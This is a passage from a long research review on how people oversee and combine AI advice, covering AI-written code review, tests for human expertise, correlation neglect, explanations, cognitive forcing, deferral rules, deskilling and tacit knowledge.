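Programmers normally propose a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. The reviewer has to judge whether the change fits the program as well as whether it runs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of merged pull requests.

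The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
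| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but it seems unlikely that reviewers found twice as much time for careful reading.

The share of pull requests that the company merged hardly changed, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The steady merge rate doesn't show that reviewers were still judging well, because it measures only how often they approved changes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 changes are good. A careful reviewer who approves 95% of the good changes and 45% of the bad ones merges 900 changes, of which 45 are bad. A careless reviewer who approves 90% of both also merges 900, of which 90 are bad.

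A bad change is reverted only if someone notices the problem. If the careful reviewer's team later spots 20% of its 45 bad changes and the careless reviewer's team spots 10% of its 90, each reverts nine. When people read less of the code, more faults may get through and a smaller share of them may be noticed, so the revert rate can stay flat. He and colleagues point out that merge and revert rates also miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label more often to safer changes. They reasonably take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage.

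Some evidence suggests that reviewers took AI-written code seriously. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. They were just as likely to get a human review, so the fall in review coverage affected both kinds of code. These figures don't measure whether reviewers caught the changes that did not fit.

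The company may be unusual, since it gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came mostly from people who submitted many changes. Human review can hold up when AI starts writing code, but it seems to suffer where output grows faster than the number of people available to check it.

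### Where overriding helped

The best results came from a minority of judges, from merchants with newer products, and from screeners who saw faulty scores. Each group could use facts that were directly relevant to the outcome and that the system lacked or had got wrong. For example, a defendant's addiction affects whether he will come to court, and a caller's description of a child may contradict a low score. Radiologists, too, made more correct decisions on average with an algorithm's predictions only when they also had information about the patient's context.

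Extra facts were not enough, however. The other 90% of judges had the same kind of access to them, and managers who hired against the test presumably thought they knew something about the applicant. The judges who did well seem to have been better at choosing which facts to use. This is hard to learn on the job because judges see outcomes only for the defendants they release, just as loan officers see outcomes only for the loans they approve. That could easily teach a judge to detain too many low-risk people.

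Heavy workloads had opposite effects in different settings. Busy clinicians can clear a pop-up by dismissing it, so more alerts tend to mean more overrides, whereas busy code reviewers can clear a pull request by approving it, so more requests tend to mean more acceptance. Judges facing an election could protect themselves by following a recommendation to detain. How often professionals override advice may therefore depend less on its quality than on which response is easiest or safest for them.

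An organisation that wants to give discretion only to people who use it well would have to compare each person's outcomes over many similar cases. It could not choose them by how often they override or how long they have done the job, because the judges who overrode well and those who overrode badly were alike in both respects. Comparing outcomes was possible in the court because it assigned defendants to judges almost at random, but in most workplaces the hardest cases go to the people with the best reputations.

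## When does a person know something the system does not?

The bail judges who made good use of private information also made better decisions than the algorithm. But a person can be less accurate than a system overall and still have useful information that the system lacks. To test for this, one has to compare cases in which the system receives identical inputs and see whether the person can still tell which will turn out differently.

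### The formal condition

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, state the condition with three quantities. X is everything the system's input contains about a case, Y is the outcome, and Ŷ is the person's prediction of that outcome. The person adds nothing to the input if

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that among cases with the same X, the prediction and the outcome are unrelated.

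Suppose 100 patients have identical records and a doctor expects 20 of them to get worse. If two of those 20 get worse, and so do eight of the other 80, the rate is 10% in both groups and her predictions add nothing. If instead five of the 20 and five of the 80 get worse, the rates are 25% and about 6%, so she is picking up something that the record lacks. Judged on accuracy alone, she would still look worse than a system that predicted no change for anybody, because she would be wrong about 20 patients and the system would be wrong about ten.

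A fact outside the input lets a person add something only if the fact affects the outcome and the person's predictions respond to it. A doctor who never asks about methotrexate will judge the prescription as the software does.

### Swapping predictions between matching cases

Records rarely contain 100 identical patients, so Alur and colleagues designed a test that needs only pairs:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs match exactly, or as closely as possible.
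2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the person's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If the person's predictions contain no information beyond X, swapping them between two matching cases makes no difference, and the real predictions should be about as accurate as a typical shuffled set. If they are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled sets, the person was using something else.

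In a small invented example, a doctor predicts which patients will come back within a week, and researchers find ten pairs of patients with matching records. For each pair, they flip a coin and swap her two predictions if it lands heads. Swapping can't change her score in four of the pairs. In three she made the same prediction for both patients, and in the fourth both patients came back but she expected only one to, so she has one error either way. In each of the other six pairs, one patient came back and she correctly predicted which one. A swap there would turn two right predictions into two wrong ones, so the shuffled predictions match her score only if all six coins land tails, which has a 1 in 64 chance. This is fairly good evidence that she had information that was not in the records, although it comes from only 12 of the 20 patients.

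Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

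| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Admitted, of those with a bad outcome | Sent home, of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have missed slightly more patients in danger than the doctors did and kept fewer people in hospital unnecessarily. Yet the doctors passed the swap test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for the score's nine inputs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those inputs, the chance of a split at least this uneven would have been less than one in ten billion.

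The doctors did have knowledge that the score lacked, but it changed few decisions. Tossing a coin in the 44 pairs that mattered would have produced about 40 more errors among 2,000 patients, so the extra knowledge improved accuracy by about two percentage points. It was also private only in the sense that the score's nine inputs did not include it. For example, the score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. If the doctors' advantage came from asking about these, a longer form could capture much of it.

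The test also assumes that the person's decision does not affect the outcome. The decision might have done so here, because a patient already in hospital may be more likely to receive an urgent procedure than an identical patient at home. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that they counted patients who returned. This reduces the problem, but a patient who went home, bled and recovered without returning would still count as someone who never needed a bed.

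*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change outcomes. It checks whether advisers' actions predict students' later results after accounting for the administrative data. This link is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers helped the right students, because help given at random would also predict results if it worked.

### Finding the groups where people add something

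Two chest X-rays are never identical, so exact pairing does not work for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace the pairs with groups of cases that a whole class of models cannot usefully tell apart. Within such a group, no model's predictions are more than weakly related to the outcome. The method then tests whether a doctor's predictions are related to the outcome within the group, and uses them to adjust the forecast only where they are.

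Suppose that half of the patients in a group have a collapsed lung and no model can distinguish them from the rest, so the best forecast from any model is 50% for everyone. A doctor flags half of the group, and she is right about 70% of the patients she flags and 70% of those she doesn't. The method would forecast 70% for the flagged patients and 30% for the others, which lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. The theorem behind the method guarantees an improvement of at least four times the square of the covariance between the doctor's predictions and the outcomes, apart from a small allowance for groups that the models can partly predict. The covariance here is 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, the same as the actual improvement.

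In an experiment on diagnosing partly or fully collapsed lungs, doctors were no better than the models on average, but their judgement improved the forecasts for a group that made up nearly 30% of patients. Their judgement also helped when several models agreed, perhaps because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

A doctor can beat the models within a group because she knows a fact that is not in the X-ray, or because she reads the X-ray in a way that none of the models can. Only the fact is private information. Her advantage in reading the X-ray could disappear with better models or more training data, so the 30% figure may not hold for newer systems.

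### Knowing more without deciding better

Someone who has private information still has to combine it with the system's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. On average, seeing the history improved the radiologists' performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not.

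Agarwal and colleagues trace this failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of what they had seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The registry entry for part of the project, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), gives dates from January to May 2022, so the AI is now several generations old. The first error would do more harm with a more accurate AI.

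People may also fail to adjust the weight they give to advice when they know something the system does not. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit naïve advice-weighting. A person makes their own forecast, then always moves it the same proportion of the way towards the system's forecast, whether or not they have information that the system lacks.

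Suppose software predicts that a café will sell 100 sandwiches every Saturday. On an ordinary Saturday the manager guesses 120 for no particular reason, and the café sells 100. On another Saturday she knows about a street festival, guesses 200, and the café sells 200. If she always orders the average of the two predictions, she orders 10 too many on the ordinary Saturday and 50 too few on the day of the festival. She gave her own guess too much weight the first time and too little the second. Using a different fixed weight would reduce one error but increase the other.

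*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests that the software ask the manager how far to adjust its forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking her for a full forecast. Her answer should be zero on the ordinary Saturday and 100 on the day of the festival. In the paper's theoretical models, this gives more accurate results because people's forecasts contain random error. If the manager forecasts total sales, she adds her own error about ordinary demand, which the software already predicts well. But she still has to recognise which of her facts the software is missing.

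### When agreement is not confirmation

The radiologists' second error is *correlation neglect*, which means treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent. It leads people to take an AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI may only have used the same evidence they did. Participants in the used-car experiment seem to have made a similar error when two verdicts from one model matched.

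*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much it can matter whether a person and an AI rely on the same evidence. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. If only the doctor's flag is known, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI also flags the patient and its evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, and the AI always reads it as the doctor does, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treated those flags as independent would put the chance at 83.1%, even though the patient probably does not have the disease.

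Correlation neglect can also make someone abandon good private information. Suppose a doctor adds up evidence in points, where positive points favour an infection. A laboratory result counts for two points, and something the patient told her counts for minus three. Her total is minus one, so she correctly decides against an infection. An AI whose only input is the same laboratory result then reports two points in favour, which gives her no new information. If she adds these points to her total, she reaches plus one and changes her mind, because she has counted the laboratory result twice and the patient's remark once.

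Amin and colleagues model this with an *overlap coefficient*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They consider someone who makes a numerical estimate, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI improves the estimate. Above one half, a weak AI makes the estimate worse, and the AI helps only if it is strong enough. If the overlap is very high, it is always best for the more accurate of the two to decide alone.

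The same team extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and varying levels of trust. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show that a more capable AI can make a person who ignores overlap less accurate, because it gives them more evidence to count twice. This can happen when

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

where trust is the weight the person puts on the AI's evidence, and 1 means no discount. At full trust, the danger begins when half of the AI's evidence is already known to the person. At a trust of 0.3, it begins at 85%. Too little trust can therefore protect people from correlation neglect. If the doctor in the example had given the AI's two points a weight of 0.3, her total would have been minus 0.4 and she would have kept her correct answer. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, MIT's own account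 of the research, describes the risk for a radiologist who assumes that a wrong diagnosis is right because the AI agrees.

Kong and colleagues estimated how 643 people combined evidence when they answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but participants gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. In a simulation, trusting the AI the right amount added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

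This is good evidence that people undertrusted the AI, but weak evidence about correlation neglect. The overlap in these data was fairly small, so the estimate of how well people allowed for it is imprecise. In the bat-and-ball experiments, by contrast, people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers. Many of those participants had little evidence of their own, so the difference in results may be due to the different tasks. The claim that stronger AI can make people worse rests mainly on the mathematics, which assumes that people add up evidence in a very regular way.

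### Sending each case to the better judge

If people are bad at combining their own knowledge with a system's advice, a rule can instead assign each case to either the person or the system, depending on which is more likely to be right. Researchers call learning such a rule from past cases *learning to defer*. This could produce complementarity without requiring anyone to judge advice, which might avoid the losses found in the Vaccaro meta-analysis.

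Applying the rule requires estimating how likely the system and the person each are to be right on each kind of case. Suppose a system is 98% accurate on 700 cases where it is confident and 65% accurate on 300 where it is not, while a person is 80% accurate on both. The system alone would get 881 of the 1,000 right, and the person alone would get 800. Giving the system the first group and the person the second would get 926 right.

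Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy for fact-checking was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and have people decide the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy, not because they thought badly of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about radiology, where it would usually be best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice, unless training could correct the two errors.

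Amin and colleagues point out that the fact-checking method assumes the AI's stated probability is enough to predict how often people will be right, which usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. They also cite a negative result about combining predictions from a person and a system. Even if both are well calibrated, so that 70% of their "70% likely" predictions come true, no method can be guaranteed to improve on both without data on how their judgements vary together, except under restrictive conditions. An organisation therefore needs records of both judgements and the outcome for the same cases. Once the system handles a group of cases alone, the organisation stops collecting those records and cannot tell whether people would now do better, unless it keeps sending a few randomly chosen cases to people.

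Better records would not solve the problem of missing facts. A rule that uses only the system's input must treat cases with the same input alike. Suppose 10,000 women have the same record as the woman with the bladder infection, and five of them take methotrexate that the record does not show. On the information it has, the software would be right to prescribe trimethoprim with 99.95% confidence. A rule based on confidence would leave all 10,000 prescriptions to the software, including the five dangerous ones, which it cannot identify.

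Alur and colleagues' method has the same limit. It can show that doctors often know something extra about a group of patients, but not which patients the unrecorded fact applies to. A practice could send the whole group to a doctor, which might be worthwhile because the combination is so dangerous, but only if the doctor asks about other medicines. Alternatively, the software could ask all 10,000 women whether another clinic prescribes them anything, take their answers as input, and send anyone who says yes to a doctor. This would work for methotrexate because somebody has already thought of the question. For a fact that nobody has thought to ask about, the practice would still depend on the patient mentioning it to someone who can stop the prescription.

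## Can people be helped to judge fit better?

Researchers have tried to improve how people override AI advice by changing what they see, when they see it, how they practise, and what earns them a bonus. A remedy improves discrimination only if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Several popular remedies mostly raise or lower both rates together, as the richest display did in the used-car experiment.

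### Explanations

Designers add explanations in the hope that people will notice when a system has a bad reason for its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested whether explanations help on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as the review with the most influential words highlighted.

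For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no reliable difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either, even when a human expert had written them. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at telling when it was right.

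Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found the same pattern in a medical task. They asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with the AI.

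| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong meant that people agreed with it more often. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, written explanations raised agreement with right advice by 4.8 points and with wrong advice by 6.5 points. They gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects were the same for a less accurate system, written explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time. People also seem to have responded more to the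 writing than to its content. When the AI was right, written explanations outperformed heat maps and similar images most clearly among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

Doctors may be harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. However, without the AI they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. Experience probably still helped, since medical students deferred more to wrong advice on the same task. The physicians' first choices improved most when they saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

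Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses but did not improve their accuracy. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. This average cannot show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or just agreed with it more.

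Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from the errors of a systematically biased model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure were right 73% of the time on their own and 61.7% of the time with the biased model. When the model also gave explanations, they were right 63.9% of the time, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

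Fok and Weld (2023) offer a reason for results like these in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person check the answer, and that for a single decision it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the system reached its answer. In their main example, an AI claims that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. A person who sees only "yes" has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, one drawn route is little help because it shows nothing about the other two.

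Highlighted words usually fail this test. A film review may open with praise for the special effects and end in disappointment. Highlighting the praise may accurately show why the AI called the review positive, but a reader has to read the rest to see that the review is negative. Highlighting works well for the question of where Albert Einstein was born, because a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to answer it.

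Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the AI's explanation let people check its answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and presumably knew the results, so this is not an independent test of their theory.

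Fit is harder to check than a route through a maze. Software could explain that trimethoprim is the guideline's first choice and that the patient's kidneys are healthy. Both statements are true and easy to confirm, but she still should not take the drug. Stating the assumptions behind the advice, such as that she takes no other medicines, would be more useful because the patient can correct them.

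### Judging before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. In one version, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI misread a quarter of the pictures.

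When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time. People with cognitive forcing did so 27% of the time, and people without AI did so 49% of the time on the same pictures. Across all the pictures, however, forcing made no real difference (57% against 56%).

Judging by these figures, forcing did make people somewhat more discerning. They followed wrong advice 48% of the time, down from 64%. The share of right advice they followed must have fallen too, from roughly 72% to 67%. The gap therefore grew from about 8 to 19 percentage points, which raises d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5. Overall accuracy hardly changed because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so following slightly less of it almost cancelled the benefit of rejecting much more wrong advice.

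Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the people who liked or trusted a design most did worst when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, only this group got reliably better at choosing both ingredients. But on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, the others improved nearly as much (17 points, compared with 21).

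*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found that asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's did not help. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had scripted its answers to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

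Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the advice first 65%. That difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. The researchers intended this as a further clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused people.

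When people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start. They had formed sound opinions but often gave them up when the AI disagreed. At first, this may even have been reasonable. Overriding a system that is 96% accurate is justified only if the evidence against its answer has a likelihood ratio above 24. If a doctor is 80% accurate alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, her disagreement has a ratio of only 4.

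But the number of disagreements should have made her suspicious. If the AI were 96% accurate, this doctor would expect to disagree with it on two recordings in ten, but in the last block she would have disagreed on eight. The participants who judged first could have noticed this, yet only a third of them reported a drop in reliability, even when asked directly. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

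Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures. Software could count disagreements across a hospital and raise an alarm when they become too common. Doctors would then have a reason to record their own answer first, even if doing so did not improve their final decision.

Xu and colleagues did find that both the public and the physicians did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its answer first. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians were particularly deferential when a written explanation came first. People who defer more also follow more correct advice, so this finding alone does not show that judging first makes people more discerning. Together with the meal experiment, it suggests that judging first gives some protection against wrong advice. It did not protect people in the heart-sound trial, perhaps because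 they believed the system more than themselves.

### Confidence, warnings and silence

A system can show people which suggestions deserve more thought, rather than making them think harder about every one. The 50 beer reviews used by Bansal and colleagues illustrate how this could work. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews on which it was most confident, but only 18 of the other 25. The likelihood ratio needed to justify an override is therefore 24 for a confident answer and about 2.6 for a less confident one.

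Someone who accepted all the AI's confident answers and judged the other reviews with the 82% accuracy people had without help would get about 89% right overall. Participants scored the same when they saw the AI's confidence. This estimate assumes that the reviews on which the AI was less confident were no harder than average for people.

Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's advice without its confidence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the confidence display. They also had to correct the AI's confidence figures before showing them, because the raw figures did not match how often it was right. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain made no detectable difference. A confidence display may also make people less likely to catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

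Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning from other models. They asked 72 physicians with training in AI to assess six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained a serious planted error in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

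The lights may have improved discrimination by helping physicians identify bad recommendations. They may instead have made physicians more sceptical of every recommendation, which also raises the score when half of the recommendations are wrong. The overall score that Qazi and colleagues report cannot distinguish between these explanations. Errors are rarer at work, so general scepticism would lead physicians to reject more correct advice there than in this study. The lights also depend on models detecting each other's mistakes, which the models may do better with planted errors than with errors that several of them share.

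A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that withheld advice on some, chosen at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they found it less tiring. Other people tended to accept less. Because all the advice was sound, the experiment measured how readily people followed it, not whether withholding some advice helps them catch errors. In practice, a system would withhold its least certain answers, but withholding the less confident half of the beer answers would have removed 18 right answers along with seven wrong ones.

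### Practice, feedback and pay

People might learn a system's weaknesses with practice. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it goes wrong there. Photographers could learn this because the failure follows a pattern and is immediately visible in the photograph.

Experience with a task only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.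 Although the experienced readers knew far more about mammograms, they had no more practice with this system's errors than the others did.

A general course on AI may not be enough either. In the first Qazi trial, planted errors misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on such risks in early medical training is still limited.

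Feedback on individual decisions has better support. Together with pay, it made Shaw and Nave's participants much better at telling right advice from wrong, a larger gain than cognitive forcing seems to have produced in the meal experiment. Employers would still need to know whether the gain lasts after the feedback stops or the system is updated.

If her employer collected past cases with known outcomes, a doctor could study 50 of her software's errors in a day, when she would otherwise learn of only a handful in a year. The cases would also have to include plenty of correct advice, or she would learn to distrust all the software's advice. Such training could cover only errors that someone had already discovered.

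Incentives can reward either judgement or agreement. Bansal and colleagues offered a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, so people could not earn it just by copying the AI, which was 84% accurate. Penda's "left in red" comparisons encouraged clinical officers to agree with the software. In Marcoccia's film experiments, money alone was not enough to protect people from wrong advice.

### Losing the skill to judge

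A person who judges first or takes over the uncertain cases needs some skill of their own, and long use of AI may erode it. The best direct evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in a smaller share of colonoscopies after its introduction than before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

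Evidence from other kinds of work is weaker. The heart-sound trial found no loss of unassisted accuracy, but 40 recordings are far too few to test for one. Participants did lose confidence in their own answers, which might matter sooner, since a doctor who stops trusting her own judgement of heart sounds may stop using it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, raises the concern that trainees who use a chatbot just to get answers may never properly learn to come up with possible diagnoses and decide which are most urgent. The warnings it cites come mainly from opinion articles and surveys.

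The beer reviews show how much a modest loss in people's accuracy could matter. The AI was right about 72% of the reviews on which it was less confident, so people who were right 82% of the time could improve on it. If their accuracy fell to 70%, they would do better, on average, to accept the AI's answers on those reviews too. The display would still identify the doubtful cases correctly, but handing them to a person would no longer make sense.

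Spotting growths is also a different skill from the one that would have protected the woman with the bladder infection, who needed a doctor in the habit of asking about other medicines. A doctor could lose that habit and still be very good at choosing antibiotics, and a test of the doctor's accuracy on written cases would not reveal the loss.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's may help preserve their diagnostic skill, although it takes longer. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring this only for a random sample of cases. Those cases would also show whether doctors' unassisted accuracy was falling.

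### What the successful remedies share

The more successful remedies gave people evidence about whether a particular suggestion was right, or made them use evidence they already had. A route drawn through a maze can show that an answer is correct, and feedback shows people which of their decisions were mistakes. A fluent explanation is much weaker evidence, because a language model can also write one for a wrong answer. Cognitive forcing adds no evidence, but in the meal experiment it seems to have made people look more closely at the picture. It did not help in the heart-sound trial, where people had already reached a conclusion from their own evidence and then abandoned it.

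These experiments mostly gave people fixed information, such as a photograph, a recording or a written case. Participants could examine it more carefully, but they could not ask the patient a question. The experiments therefore did not test what the doctor prescribing trimethoprim most needed, a prompt to find out what was missing from the record.

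## Why is expert judgement hard to write down as rules?

To remind its doctors to look for what is missing from the record, a practice could give them a card that reads "Before prescribing, ask about other medicines." The card might have protected the woman with the bladder infection. But an experienced doctor also notices when a patient hesitates before answering, asks again in different words, and leaves the question for later when someone is too ill to talk. She might not be able to tell a trainee much about how she decides.

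When an expert struggles to write her judgement down as rules, one could conclude that she cannot state what she knows, that no finite set of rules captures it, or that no machine can have it. Writers on tacit knowledge often do not separate these claims, but the evidence that experts cannot state their knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that machines cannot have it.

### Clues that people use but cannot list

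The best-known account of such knowledge is by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His paper *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) starts with sight. When people move a hand in front of their eyes, its image changes in size, shape and colour, yet they see a single, unchanging hand. They do this by using clues from the edge of the visual field, the eye muscles and the inner ear, without attending to any of them. A person who looks at a finger through a pinhole loses some of those clues, and the finger seems to swell as it comes closer. Polanyi called awareness of the clues *subsidiary* and awareness of the finger *focal*, and said that people attend from the clues to the whole.

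The clues people rely on are hard to list because they cannot feel some of them, such as the tightening of the eye muscles, and others stop working as clues when people attend to them directly. For example, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may no longer be able to play, and a doctor who tries to report everything she notices during a consultation may do the consultation badly.

Polanyi thought that identifying a disease or a plant is like recognising a familiar face, which people can pick out from thousands without being able to explain how. He argued that teachers can pass on this knowledge without being able to state all of it, because students have to discover the rest for themselves, and that the students cannot state it afterwards either.

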